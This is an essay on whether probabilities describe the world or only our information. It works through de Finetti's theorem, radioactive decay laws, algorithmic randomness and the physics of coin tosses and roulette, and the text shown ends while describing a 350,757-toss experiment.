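The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made Jaynes's view popular with a short essay, *Probability is in the Mind*. In its opening example, somebody tells you that a coin is biased, but not which way or by how much, and you toss it and cover it with your hand. You have no more reason to expect heads than tails, so you should give heads a probability of 0.5. But if the coin has a tendency to land heads in some fraction of tosses, 0.5 is the only value that fraction can't have, because the coin is biased. Your 0.5 therefore describes your information rather than the coin's tendency.

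Next, Yudkowsky imagines a machine that tosses coins and gets heads half the time. A robot with sharp eyes and a good grasp of physics watches the machine get ready for each toss and predicts the result with 90% accuracy. Before a particular toss, the robot may give heads a probability of 0.9 while you give it 0.5. You are each reasoning correctly from different information. You are also both well calibrated, since heads comes up half the time when you give it 0.5 and 90% of the time when the robot gives it 0.9. Yudkowsky concludes that there is no "real probability" of heads, and that probabilities express uncertainty, which only agents can have.

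A card puzzle supports the idea that probabilities depend on what someone has learned. A player draws two cards from a pack of four: the ace of spades, the ace of hearts, and the twos of the same suits. There are six equally likely pairs. If you ask whether she has at least one ace and she says yes, five pairs remain, and the probability that she has both aces is 1/5. If you ask whether she has the ace of spades and she says yes, three pairs remain, and the probability is 1/3. It would also be 1/3 for the ace of hearts. The difference looks paradoxical because any ace she holds must be one of these two, but the probabilities describe what the person asking knows, and the two questions rule out different pairs.

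Believers in chance can accept nearly all of this. Lewis's averaging rule also gives 0.5 for the biased coin. If you are 50% confident that the chance of heads is 0.3 and 50% confident that it is 0.7, your credence in heads should be ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.5. The example only refutes someone who thinks that chance is the *only* kind of probability, as the frequentist in Yudkowsky's essay does. The two coins still differ in how you should update after a toss. If a coin that you know to be fair lands heads, your credence in heads on the next toss stays at 0.5, but for the coin with the unknown bias it rises to 0.58.

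Yudkowsky's robot improves on your forecast of 0.5 for the machine's tosses because there was something about the coin that you hadn't seen. The example doesn't show that more information can always improve a forecast. On the standard reading of quantum mechanics, a robot that knew every detail of a radium atom and its surroundings would still give the atom a probability of one half of decaying within 1,600 years. If that reading is right, the number does not reflect missing information.

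### From "some" to "all"

Examples with coins, cards and urns show that some probabilities express ignorance, but not that all of them do. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay correctly objected that probabilities based on ignorance do not rule out an objective kind. The claim that all probabilities express ignorance therefore needs a further premise.

If determinism is true, as Laplace supposed, the complete state of the world fixes every outcome, so anyone who gives an outcome a probability strictly between 0 and 1 must lack some information. But determinism is a claim about physics, and thought experiments with coins can't establish it. De Finetti did not rely on it. Suppes, in *Some Philosophical Reflections on de Finetti's Thought*, describes him as rejecting both determinism and indeterminism.

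Another possible premise is that every probability in practice depends on somebody's judgement. The statistician David Spiegelhalter makes this argument in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*, first published in December 2024. He notes that people can check a temperature forecast with a thermometer, but there is no "probability-ometer" for a forecast of a 70% chance of rain. He sometimes asks an audience for the probability that his coin will land heads, then reveals that it has two heads. Their answer of 50% depended on trusting him. He also discusses a trial of the steroid dexamethasone in more than 6,000 people in hospital with COVID-19. Among patients on ventilators, the daily risk of death was 29% lower with the drug, and the probability of so large a difference arising if the drug did nothing was 0.0001. The 0.0001 figure assumes that all the patients in a group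 had the same underlying probability of surviving for 28 days. That assumption was certainly false, but the trial's conclusion was sound and saved hundreds of thousands of lives.

Another statistician, Andrew Gelman, replied in *Why probability probably doesn’t exist* (2025) that this is true of all applied mathematics. If someone draws a triangle on the ground, its angles won't add up to exactly 180 degrees, because the earth isn't flat. In that sense straight lines don't exist either, and there is no reason to single out probability. Gelman's reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but the ground does have a shape, which the triangle describes approximately. The

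 question that remains is whether some probabilities are also approximate descriptions of something outside the forecaster's mind. Spiegelhalter himself allows a "pseudo-objective" probability for roulette wheels, shuffled cards, gas molecules and the inheritance of genes, and he sets the quantum world aside.

The remaining argument is that chances are unnecessary. If people could reason about coins, patients and atoms exactly as they do now without assuming that chances exist, they would have little reason to assume it. De Finetti provided the mathematics for this argument in 1931.

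### De Finetti's theorem

A series of trials is **exchangeable** for someone if the order of the results doesn't affect the probability she gives them. Suppose she draws marbles from an urn of red and blue marbles, putting each one back before drawing again. Her credences are exchangeable if she gives "red, red, blue" the same probability as "red, blue, red" and "blue, red, red", and does the same for longer series.

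Exchangeable trials need not be independent. Someone who treats draws of marbles as independent would not change her credence that the next marble is red after seeing a hundred reds in a row. With exchangeable credences, she can learn from the number of reds she has seen, but their order makes no difference.

De Finetti's theorem applies to a series of yes-or-no trials that could go on forever. If someone's credences about the series are exchangeable, there is exactly one weighting μ of the numbers θ between 0 and 1 such that her probability for any particular series of r reds and b blues is

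∫₀¹ θʳ(1 − θ)ᵇ μ(dθ)

θʳ(1 − θ)ᵇ is the probability of that series if the draws are independent and each has a chance θ of being red. The integral averages this probability over all values of θ, weighted by μ. So her credences are exactly those of a person who believes that there is a fixed chance of red, doesn't know what it is, and has opinions μ about it, even if she doesn't believe in any such chance herself.

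*De Finetti's Gambit* (Schwarz 2025) sketches a proof that starts with the first ten draws in a series of a million. Given the total number of reds in the million, exchangeability makes every arrangement of them equally probable, so the first ten draws are like ten marbles taken blindly from an urn of a million. Removing ten marbles hardly changes the mixture that remains, so the draws are almost independent, with a probability of red equal to the proportion of reds in the million. The approximation improves as the series gets longer and is exact in the limit. The unknown "chance" is the proportion of reds in an endless series.

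The theorem can fail for a series that has to end. If she draws both marbles without replacement from an urn holding one red and one blue, "red, blue" and "blue, red" each have probability one half. These credences are exchangeable, but no mixture of independent draws with a fixed chance of red produces them, because any such mixture gives some probability to two marbles of the same colour.

### Learning as if there were a chance

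Suppose she initially considers every proportion of red marbles in the urn equally likely, so that μ is uniform. The integral then equals r! b!/(r + b + 1)!. She draws ten marbles, and seven are red. Her initial probability for the exact series she saw was 7! × 3!/11!, or 1/1,320. Her initial probability for that series followed by another red was 8! × 3!/12!, or 1/1,980. Her probability of a red on the eleventh draw, given the first ten, is the second number divided by the first, or 8/12, about 67%.

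She can get this result more quickly by starting with the numbers 1 and 1, adding 1 to the first for every red and 1 to the second for every blue, and dividing the first number by the sum of the two. After seven reds and three blues she has 8 and 4, which gives 8/12. The rule gives 1/2 before any draws and 2/3 after a single red. It also respects exchangeability, since "red, red, blue" has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 and "red, blue, red" has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, and both equal 1/12.

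Someone can follow this rule by counting marbles and betting on the next one, without the idea of an unknown chance. The resulting bets are the same as those of a person who is estimating an unknown quantity and growing more certain of it. After 10 draws, that person's estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.13. After 700 reds in 1,000 draws, her credence in red is 701/1,002, just under 70%, and the standard deviation is about 0.014.

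In this example the unknown quantity is real, since the urn contains some proportion of red marbles, though a proportion is not a chance. For a coin or a medical treatment, it is harder to say what the unknown quantity would be, and de Finetti argued that it need not correspond to anything real.

### The 2025 exchange

Herrmann, Levinstein and Mohseni (2025), in *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*, used de Finetti's theorem to argue that statistical reasoning can do without chances. The map in the title is our beliefs, and the territory is the world. On their view, a doctor who gives a treatment a 60% chance of success is reporting her own credence, not a measured property of the drug. She began with exchangeable credences about patients, and after learning of many outcomes, her credences match those of someone who is nearly certain that the chance is close to 0.6. She makes the same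 predictions and responds to new data in the same way whether or not she believes such a chance exists.

*Chance is in the Map, not the Territory* defends a weaker claim than its title suggests. Its three authors lean towards thinking that chances don't exist, but they argue only that "we don't need them to exist" for our reasoning to work. A commenter called TAG objected that probability may be in both the map and the territory. If chances are real, an experimenter could start with a credence of 0.5 that a photon will give a certain result, find that half of the photons do, and end with a credence of 0.5 that equals the chance. Herrmann agreed that the theorem "doesn't rule out chances", and that some versions of quantum mechanics include them as a basic feature, so nobody who takes those versions seriously should rule chances out.

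The theorem also depends on exchangeability, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that reasonable people's credences are usually exchangeable. His objection was to de Finetti and his successors, but it also applies to Herrmann and colleagues. In *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, Schwarz imagines 20 coin tosses that alternate perfectly between heads and tails, ending in tails. Most people would expect heads next, but they would have no idea what to expect after an irregular series with the same ten heads and ten tails. Someone with exchangeable credences must give heads the same probability in both cases, because only the numbers of heads and tails count.

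A small suspicion of a pattern is enough to produce the difference. Suppose someone gives a probability of one in a million to the hypothesis that the tosses strictly alternate, starting with heads, and otherwise reasons as in the urn example. The alternating series has a probability of about 1 in 3.9 million under the urn reasoning and 1 under the hypothesis of alternation. After 20 alternating tosses, her credence in the hypothesis has risen from one in a million to about 80%, and her credence in heads on the next toss is about 90%, compared with 50% after the irregular series.

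De Finetti's followers usually reply that weaker symmetries are enough, for example one that takes account of which results follow which. Schwarz thinks reasonable credences lack these symmetries too, because they mix many hypotheses, including patterns of every kind. He suggests setting aside a finite list of patterned series and assuming exchangeability for the rest. The theorem then still applies to the rest, as it does for the person in the example. But she is now undecided between patterns and chances, and deciding which patterns belong on the list takes a judgement about the world, not just mathematics.

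Whether a person judges events to be exchangeable also depends on what they know. Someone who knows only that the machine in Yudkowsky's example tosses coins may treat its tosses as exchangeable. The robot can't, because it has separate information about each toss. For radium atoms of the same kind, no one has found any information that would justify treating one atom differently from another. Believers in chance can explain this symmetry by saying that the atoms all have the same chance of decaying, whereas a follower of de Finetti has to take it as given or explain it by some other fact about the atoms.

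Schwarz nevertheless thinks that basic chances have a worse problem. He imagines God creating a world by turning a dial to set a coin's chance of heads, and then choosing how each toss lands. Unless the dial is at 0 or 1, any series of results is compatible with its setting, so it is mysterious why the results should be evidence about the setting. For de Finetti there is no mystery, because the usual rule for learning about chances follows from the symmetry of a person's credences about results.

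Schwarz also offers an explanation for why people's credences are close to exchangeable even if ideal reasoning doesn't require it. Fifty coin tosses have about 1.1 quadrillion possible outcomes, and no brain could store a credence for each. It could instead keep two running totals, like those in the urn example, which take almost no memory. Schwarz concludes that the reality of chances is an illusion produced by the way our brains store information. This may well explain why people think in terms of chances, but it is not evidence that there are none, since brains would store information this way in a world with chances too.

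The half-life of radium-227 is about 42 minutes, and it would be absurd if a scientist could make it 42 years for herself by having unusual credences. Schwarz answers that someone who talks about chances in de Finetti's way needn't think they depend on her beliefs, any more than the weather does. He would also add a standard for reasonable starting credences, so that the scientist with unusual credences is wrong. This brings the view much closer to ordinary belief in chance and further from de Finetti, who allowed coherent people to have different credences.

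## How a probabilistic law can be exact while each outcome stays unpredictable

Believers in chance and followers of de Finetti disagree about what a half-life describes, but they calculate with the same law of radioactive decay. The law rests on the assumption that atoms do not age, so a radium-226 atom's chance of decaying within the next year is the same whether it formed this morning or 10,000 years ago. Its probability of lasting t years is

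2^(−t/1600)

where 1,600 years is the half-life of radium-226, the longest-lived kind of radium. For one year the formula gives 0.99957. The chance that the atom decays within the year is therefore about 0.00043, or one in 2,300.

People call laws like this exact even though nobody can predict when a particular atom will decay. This sounds contradictory mainly because "exact" can mean several things.

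### What "exact" can mean

Calling the law of radioactive decay exact may mean that it gives a definite probability of decay for every atom and every period. For a radium-226 atom, that probability is 0.00043 for the next year and about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ for the next second. A law that is exact in this sense can still give the wrong probabilities.

Or they may mean that larger collections of atoms match the law more closely. Out of a billion radium atoms, about 433,000 will decay in the next year, and the actual number will usually be within several hundred of that.

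The claim that no further fact about an atom would improve the prediction is much stronger than the other two and doesn't follow from them. An insurer's tables give every 40-year-old a definite probability of dying within a year, and the proportion who die among a million policyholders comes close to it, but a doctor who examines one of them may be able to make a far better prediction for that person. In the baker's system, the record of lefts and rights follows the coin-toss law exactly, yet anyone who knew the starting point could predict every entry. Nobody knows of a fact that would improve the prediction for a radium atom, and whether one could exist depends on how one interprets quantum mechanics.

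The law could be exact in every other sense even if nobody had measured its constant well. For the half-life of radium-226, Chisté and Bé (2006), in *Comments on evaluation*, averaged the five measurements with stated uncertainties that they found in the literature, dating from 1949 to 1966, and got 1,600 ± 7 years. The five results differ somewhat more than their stated uncertainties would suggest. ENSDF's *226Ra α decay (1603 y)* (2023), an entry in a reference database for nuclear physicists, gives 1,603 years. Using that figure changes the calculated chance of decay within a year from 0.0004331 to 0.0004323, though the atoms are the same.

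### Why large samples are predictable

A gram of radium-226 contains about 2.7 × 10²¹ atoms. Multiplying this number by each atom's chance of decaying in the next second gives about 37 billion expected decays. *Radium-226* (2024), a product sheet from the US government's isotope programme, has the same figure.

How far the actual number is likely to stray from this depends on the variance, which is p(1 − p) for one atom with a chance p of decaying. For independent atoms, the variances add up. Suppose that two atoms deviate from their averages by d₁ and d₂. The square of their total deviation is

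d₁² + d₂² + 2d₁d₂

Each deviation is zero on average, and because the atoms are independent, the average of d₁d₂ is the product of the two averages, which is also zero. The variance of the sum is therefore the sum of the two variances. So the total for n atoms has a variance of np(1 − p) and a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)).

The expected number of decays, np, grows in proportion to n, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of n. Dividing one by the other gives the scatter as a share of the expected number. When p is tiny, this is very nearly

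1 / √(np)

or one over the square root of the expected number of decays. For a gram of radium, the standard deviation is about 190,000 decays, or five parts in a million. A millionth of a gram should produce 37,000 decays a second, give or take about 190, which is half a percent. For a billionth of a gram the figures are 37 and 6, and the scatter is 16%.

As the sample gets larger, the scatter grows in absolute terms, from 6 to 190,000 in these examples, but shrinks relative to the total. Later outcomes don't compensate for earlier ones. If a fair coin starts with ten heads in a row, the expected surplus of heads over tails is still ten after a further million tosses, but the expected share of heads overall is 50.0005%.

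The rule depends on the events being independent. If radium atoms decayed simultaneously in groups of 100, the average number of decays would be the same but the standard deviation would be ten times as large.

Most of the uncertainty in predicting a gram of radium-226's decay count from its published half-life comes from the half-life rather than from chance. The half-life is uncertain by 7 years in 1,600, which makes the prediction uncertain by about 160 million decays a second. That is more than 800 times the random scatter of about 190,000. Better measurements can reduce the uncertainty in the half-life, but they can't reduce the scatter unless someone discovers a difference between the atoms that helps predict which will decay.

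### Testing a law that permits everything

No possible record of decays would strictly contradict the decay law. For example, a gram of radium could go a whole second without a decay. The law gives this a probability of e to the power of minus 37 billion, which is tiny but not zero. Physicists would still abandon the law if they saw this happen and could rule out a broken detector.

Cournot's principle, named after the nineteenth-century French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, is the usual way to connect probabilities to facts. Under this principle, if someone picks out an event of very small probability in advance, we should expect it not to happen. Picking the event in advance is essential because every possible record of 100 tosses of a fair coin has the same probability, about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and one of them has to occur. A record therefore isn't evidence that the coin is unfair merely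 because it was improbable.

A significance test applies the same idea to data. Suppose a physicist predicts that a small sample of radium will average 100 decays a minute, with a standard deviation of 10, and then counts 140 in one minute. If the prediction is true, the probability of counting 140 or more is about 1 in 11,000. If she had decided beforehand to reject the prediction when the probability of a count at least as high as hers was below 1 in 1,000, she should now reject it. By following this rule, she would reject a true prediction in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tests on average.

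The test doesn't show what she should believe instead. To work that out, she has to compare hypotheses by their **likelihoods**, meaning how probable each one makes the data. A count of exactly 140 is about 840 times as probable if the true average is 130 as it is if the average is 100. But if her credence beforehand was 0.1% for 130 and 99.9% for 100, her credence in 130 would now be only about 46%. A second count would probably show which average is right.

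Vervoort (2026), in *A unified interpretation of probability*, defends a version of frequentism on the ground that physicists always check a probability by measuring a frequency, and can make the margin of error as small as they need by running more trials. He adds that a theory is at risk when measured frequencies *consistently* miss its predictions. After a single surprise, physicists first look for a change in the conditions. If repeated measurements of a magnetic field give 0.5 tesla and all later ones give 0.7, they suspect the surroundings or the instrument. This account of testing could be right even if probabilities are not frequencies.

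The physicist might have counted 140 decays only because her sample is larger than she thought. To test the law's form, she needs to check whether the counts fall off over time as the formula requires, and whether a thousand one-minute counts scatter with a variance close to their average. If atoms decayed in groups, the counts would fail the second check even if their average were correct.

### Laws that forbid patterned histories

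Cournot's principle is advice to people who use a probabilistic law, and the law itself still permits any sequence of outcomes. A fair coin tossed forever could land heads every time, and a person who saw that whole infinite sequence would be badly misled about the coin. The sequence has probability zero, but that doesn't make it impossible, because every infinite sequence of tosses has probability zero.

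*Algorithmic Randomness and Probabilistic Laws* (Barrett and Chen, 2023) proposes replacing probabilistic laws with stricter ones. Its law for a fair coin requires the infinite sequence of results to be random in a sense that the mathematician Per Martin-Löf defined in 1966, which makes heads on every toss physically impossible.

Martin-Löf called a sequence of coin flips typical if it has no probability-zero property that a computer program could test for. He counted only testable properties because every sequence has the property of being exactly that sequence, which has probability zero, so otherwise no sequence would be typical. A test is a series of shrinking sets of sequences, generated by a program, in which the nth set has a probability of at most 1/2ⁿ. A sequence fails the test if it belongs to every set. In one test, the nth set contains the sequences that begin with n heads, and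 only the sequence that is heads forever fails.

A sequence is **Martin-Löf random** if it passes every such test. The tests can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, because there are no more of them than there are programs. Each test rules out a set of sequences with probability zero, and combining a numbered list of such sets still gives probability zero, so almost every sequence is random. In a random sequence the share of heads tends to exactly one half, every finite run of results turns up somewhere, and no program can win unlimited money by betting on the next result. Strict alternation of heads and tails is not random, and neither is the sequence that writes out the binary numbers in order (0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on), even though every block of digits occurs in it as often as expected from fair coin tosses.

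Under the ordinary law, the share of heads tends to one half with probability 1. Under the new law, it does so with certainty. *Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality* (Barrett, Chen and Lopez-Wild, 2026) emphasises this difference, but in practice nobody could observe it. A random sequence can begin with a million heads, so the new law permits every finite record that the old one did. It therefore doesn't help the physicist wondering about her 140 decays.

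### Deriving the Principal Principle

The new laws may do more to explain the link between chance and credence. Lewis's Principal Principle requires a coin's chance of landing heads to constrain a person's beliefs, but nobody has found an uncontroversial reason why it should. *Algorithmic Randomness, Exchangeability, and the Principal Principle* (Barrett and Chen 2025) derives the requirement from laws of this kind and de Finetti's theorem.

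Suppose someone is certain of the new law, and her credences are exchangeable given that law. By de Finetti's theorem, her credences are a weighted mixture of independent tosses with various fixed chances of heads, where the weights are her credences about the long-run share of heads. The new law logically implies that this share is one half, so she must be certain of that too, and all the weight falls on one half. Her credence in heads on any toss is then exactly one half, even after she learns the results of other tosses, and her credence in any particular series of n results is 1/2ⁿ.

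The same argument would be circular with the ordinary law, under which a long-run share of one half has a chance of 1 but is not guaranteed. Moving from that chance to a credence of 1 would require a rule that credence should match chance, which is what the argument is supposed to establish.

The law alone isn't enough, though, because someone could without contradiction be certain of it and also certain that the first million tosses will land heads. Exchangeability rules this out, and Barrett and Chen treat it as part of ordinary inductive reasoning, which nobody can justify from first principles. A believer in chance may reply that the order of the tosses doesn't matter because each toss has the same chance. If that is the only good reason for exchangeability, the derivation relies on chance after all. Still, the derivation reduces the mystery of the Principal Principle to the existing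 problem of justifying induction.

The law still relies on probability. *Irreversibility and randomness* (2025) notes that algorithmic randomness is always relative to an assumed probability measure. A sequence with 90% heads can be random for a coin with a 90% chance of heads but not for a fair one, so the law must specify the probability to determine which sequences it permits. In *Laws of Nature as Constraints* (2021), the philosopher Emily Adlam worried that if laws simply restrict what can happen, none of them can be fundamentally probabilistic, and suggested that a law could instead assign probabilities to different restrictions.

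It is also unclear which kind of randomness nature would require. The mathematician Claus-Peter Schnorr proposed a definition slightly weaker than Martin-Löf's, so every Martin-Löf random sequence also satisfies Schnorr's. Even a complete infinite history could therefore fit a law based on either definition. Barrett and Chen accept that their approach exposes new ways in which the evidence can fail to determine the laws.

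Real histories may also be finite, and there is no standard definition of randomness for finite sequences. For these, Barrett and Chen require that the share of heads be close to one half and that no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. Both thresholds are matters of convention. For a universe with 2¹⁰⁰ tosses, the resulting credence in heads on a single toss is within 10⁻¹⁴ of one half, which is effectively exact. The guarantee is much weaker for long series. The credence in a particular run of 1,024 tosses is guaranteed only to be within about 10⁻¹¹ of the run's probability, which is less than 10⁻³⁰⁸, so the credence could still be wrong by an enormous factor.

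### Random sequences and chance events

Randomness in Martin-Löf's sense is a property of a sequence, whereas chance is a property of the process that produces each result. A fair coin can land heads 100 times in a row. Each head came up by chance, but the record isn't random, because a very short program can print it. The article on chance and randomness in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a less extreme example, a fair coin that lands heads more than 700 times in 1,000 tosses. A program can use the surplus of heads to store the record in fewer than 1,000 binary digits. The article suggests that this could quite easily happen by chance, but the probability is only about 4 in 10³⁸. The example still works because the outcome is possible.

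Some chance processes naturally produce patterns. If rain tends to follow rain, the record of wet and dry days will contain long runs, and knowing today's weather will help predict tomorrow's, even though chance affects each day's weather.

A sequence can also look random when no chance is involved. The Mersenne Twister, a widely used program for generating "random" numbers, calculates each number from earlier ones by a fixed rule. It passes many statistical tests and repeats only after 2¹⁹⁹³⁷ − 1 steps, yet anyone who has the rule and the starting numbers can predict all its output. By Martin-Löf's definition the output isn't random, because a program produces it.

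If the binary digits of the starting point in the baker's system form a Martin-Löf random sequence, so does its record of lefts and rights, even though each step still follows from the one before. Barrett, Chen and Lopez-Wild apply this idea to Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic version of quantum mechanics in which particles always have definite positions. If the initial positions are random in the right sense, the results of measurements must be too, with the frequencies that physicists observe. But a demon who knew every position could choose each measurement so as to get the same result every time. The guarantee therefore covers only series of measurements that a program could specify, which excludes the demon's choices because no program could encode what the demon knows.

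### When the law is itself approximate

The assumption that atoms do not age is only nearly true. The Soviet physicist Leonid Khalfin showed in the 1950s that a quantum system with a lowest possible energy cannot decay exponentially at all times. *Full time nonexponential decay in double-barrier quantum structures* notes that this result applies to the vast majority of systems in nature.

In quantum theory, an unstable state has a spread of possible energies. If ρ(E) describes how they are distributed, the probability that the state has survived until time t is

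P(t) = |∫ ρ(E) e^(−iEt/ħ) dE|²

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The result is exactly exponential if the energies follow a particular bell-like curve that extends downwards without limit. Real systems have a lowest energy, and cutting the curve off there produces a tail at very late times, in which the survival probability falls as a power of time, much more slowly than an exponential. There is a departure at the start as well. If the energies have a finite standard deviation σ, the survival probability begins as approximately 1 − σ²t²/ħ². Halving a very short period then cuts the chance of decay to a quarter, whereas the exponential law would cut it to a half.

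These departures are extremely hard to observe. *Quantum Late-Time Decay and Channel Dependence* (Giacosa, Kolbus and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an excited hydrogen atom with an average lifetime of 1.6 billionths of a second. The early departure happens within roughly a billionth of that lifetime. The late one begins after about 125 lifetimes, when the exponential law predicts that only about 5 in 10⁵⁵ atoms are still excited. *Nonexponential tunneling decay of a single ultracold atom* (2017) reports that searches for late departures in radioactive nuclei have also been unsuccessful.

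Experimenters had more success with systems they could design. According to *(Oscillating) non-exponential decays of unstable states* (2012), the first clear observation of a departure from the exponential law came in 1997, when S. R. Wilkinson and colleagues held cold sodium atoms in an accelerating trap made of light and found that the atoms' escape by quantum tunnelling did not follow the law at early times. In 2006, C. Rothe, S. I. Hintschich and A. P. Monkman reported that the light from fluorescent substances departed from the law at late times, starting after 8 to 20 lifetimes.

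Giacosa and colleagues then tested five dyes and found a late tail in two of them, erythrosine B and eosine Y. They fitted each of these two dyes' light in two colour bands with two formulas, each with five adjustable numbers. One formula added two exponentials, and the other combined an exponential with a power-law tail. The likelihoods favoured the formula with the tail in all four records. In a significance test at the common threshold of 0.05, the two exponentials failed in all four records, but the formula with the tail also failed in two, with probabilities of 0.0035 and 0.0005 for a misfit at least as large, so it still doesn't fully describe the data.

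The tail may not be a quantum effect. If the dye molecules' surroundings vary, each molecule could decay exactly exponentially at its own rate, and the mixture would still have a slow tail because the longest-lived molecules would dominate at the end. Giacosa, Kolbus and colleagues (2026), in *Late-Time Power Laws in Fluorescence Decays*, found that simple models of this kind change too gradually from exponential decay to the tail to match the data. Collisions between excited molecules can also produce a tail, but in the simplest model it would have the same shape in both colour bands, and the measured tails differ. More complicated models could still explain the tail without a quantum effect, so the evidence for late departures from exponential decay is less secure than the evidence for early ones.

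Suppose, however, that a tail is a quantum effect, and that the number of surviving molecules in it falls in proportion to 1/t. A molecule that has lasted 20 lifetimes then has a one-half chance of lasting 40, whereas the exponential law gives about 2 in a billion. The molecule's chance of decaying depends on its age, contrary to the exponential law. But its decay is as much a matter of chance as before, because it still has a definite probability of decaying in any period and nobody can predict when it will. The gap between one half and 2 in a billion is an approximation error. Radium's decay law presumably contains such an error too, though it is far too small for anyone to have detected.

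## Probabilities for coins, dice and other deterministic systems

Nobody knows of anything that makes one radium atom decay before another, but once a tossed coin leaves the thumb, its speed, its spin and gravity determine which way up it will land. Coins still land heads about half the time, whoever tosses them, so a deterministic process can produce steady frequencies.

### Keller's coin

In 1986 the mathematician Joseph Keller worked out how this happens for a simplified coin. It is infinitely thin, starts heads up, spins end over end without air resistance, and lands without bouncing at the height it started from. If it leaves the hand at an upward speed u, it stays in the air for 2u/g seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If it makes ω turns a second, the total number of turns is

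N = 2uω/g

The coin lands heads if N, the number of turns it makes, is within a quarter of a whole number, and tails otherwise. A coin that leaves at 2.45 metres a second and spins 38 times a second is in the air for half a second, makes 19 turns and lands heads. At 2.49 metres a second, it makes 19.3 turns and lands tails.

Every possible toss can be plotted as a point on a graph with upward speed on one axis and spin on the other. *Probability, physics, and the coin toss* (Mahadevan and Yong, 2011) describes how this graph divides into alternating strips of heads and tails. The boundaries are hyperbolas because N depends only on the product of speed and spin. The strips get thinner as the toss gets more vigorous. At an upward speed of 0.245 metres a second, a coin has to spin more than five times a second to land tails. At 2.45 metres a second, one extra turn per second is enough to cross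 a whole strip.

People can't repeat a toss exactly. Suppose that someone's tosses average m turns, and that the number of turns varies on a bell curve with a standard deviation of s. Unless s is very small, the probability of heads is very nearly

½ + (2/π) cos(2πm) e^(−2π²s²)

If the standard deviation of the number of turns is one turn, the probability of heads is within two billionths of one half, whether the average is 19 turns or 15.3. If the standard deviation is half a turn, the probability is still within half a percentage point of one half. Only an unusually consistent tosser can move it much further. With an average of exactly 19 turns and a standard deviation of a tenth of a turn, about 98.8% of tosses would land heads.

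Keller proved more generally that, for any smooth spread of starting speeds and spins, the probability of heads tends to one half as the speed and spin increase without limit. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that such limits explain much about real games, noting in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* that a roulette wheel spinning at close to the speed of light would vaporise in a thermonuclear reaction. But the bell-curve calculation doesn't need a limit, and an ordinary toss is vigorous enough for it to apply.

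### The method of arbitrary functions

Henri Poincaré had used the same reasoning for roulette in the 1890s, and Johannes von Kries had done so several years before him. Their approach is called the **method of arbitrary functions** because almost any smooth distribution of starting speeds gives nearly the same probabilities.

Gallow's version uses a wheel with 36 equal pockets, alternately black and red, so the colour changes every ten degrees. If friction slows the wheel at a constant rate δ, a wheel that starts at V degrees a second turns through V²/2δ degrees before it stops. If δ is 20 degrees per second per second, a wheel that starts at 400 degrees a second turns through 4,000 degrees, and one that starts at 400.5 turns through 4,010, one pocket further. A croupier whose spins vary by a few per cent will therefore get black about half the time.

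The method makes two assumptions. The first is that the proportion of starting conditions leading to a given outcome is about the same in every small region, a property of the physics that the philosopher Michael Strevens calls microconstancy. The second is that the probability of a starting condition changes little between one strip and the next. De Canson (2022), in *Objectivity and the Method of Arbitrary Functions*, observes that each assumption can make up for weakness in the other. The thinner the strips, the more uneven the spread of starting conditions can be.

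So the functions aren't completely arbitrary. If a croupier could produce only the speeds that lead to black, black would always win. The statistician Persi Diaconis had engineers at Harvard build a machine with similar control over coin tosses. As Texas Public Radio reported in *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004), a coin that the machine launches in exactly the same way lands in exactly the same way. Results usually vary because people give each toss a different height and speed.

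The proportions don't have to be equal. If most of a die's mass is opposite the 6, a larger share of starting conditions leads to a 6, so the method gives it a probability above 1/6. If the black pockets of a roulette wheel have more friction than the red ones, black is more likely. These biases come from the object and exist whether or not anyone knows about them.

The tosses must also be independent for the share of heads to become steady. Gallow argues that if nothing about one toss affects another, a smooth probability distribution over the starting conditions of both makes their results independent. The share of heads then steadies over many tosses, as the decay rate does in a large sample of radium.

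The method doesn't explain why the starting speeds of people's tosses are smoothly spread. Given the actual frequencies of those speeds, it produces frequencies of heads. That is still progress, because the frequencies of heads are nearly the same for almost any spread of speeds, so predicting them doesn't require measuring the speeds.

### Why real coins favour the side they started on

Real coins don't spin perfectly end over end, and in 2007 Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery worked out what happens when they wobble. If an arrow stuck straight out of the heads side of a coin that starts heads up, it would circle around the fixed direction of the coin's angular momentum at a constant angle ψ. In Keller's toss ψ is 90 degrees, and the arrow points above the horizontal exactly half the time. If ψ is smaller, the circle tilts towards the side where the arrow began, as Bayesian Spectacles'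 *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) explains.

A little geometry gives the size of the effect. When the arrow has gone through an angle φ of its circle, its height is cos²ψ + sin²ψ cos φ, where 1 is straight up. For ψ between 45 and 90 degrees, the share of the circle on which the height is positive is

½ + (1/π) arcsin(cot²ψ)

A vigorously tossed coin is about equally likely to land at any point of the circle, so this share is also the probability that it lands with its starting side up. At 80 degrees, the probability is 51%. At 45 degrees or less, the coin wobbles like a Frisbee and never turns over, so it always lands with that side up.

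Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery measured the wobble of real tosses by attaching ribbons to coins and filming others with high-speed cameras, and predicted that a coin would land on its starting side about 51% of the time. Throwing the coin harder doesn't reduce this bias, because it depends on the tilt and not on the speed.

A one-point bias is hard to detect. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads has a standard deviation of half a point, so a surplus of one point would not be very surprising. Su estimates in *Are Coins Fair?* that it would take about 250,000 tosses to tell 51% from 50% with any confidence. That is more than necessary, since one point would then be ten standard deviations. Janet Larwood and Priscilla Ku at Berkeley had made 40,000 tosses by 2009, with mixed results. Larwood always started with heads up, and 10,231 of her 20,000 tosses landed heads. Ku always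 started with tails up, and 10,014 of her 20,000 landed tails.

### The experiment with 350,757 tosses

*Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2025) found this tendency in the average tosser. Forty-eight people tossed coins of 44 kinds a total of 350,757 times, some of them in "marathons" of up to 12 hours. They worked in sequences of about 100 tosses, choosing the first starting side at random and beginning each later toss with the side that had just come up. They caught the coin in the hand, repeated the toss if they dropped it, and filmed themselves.

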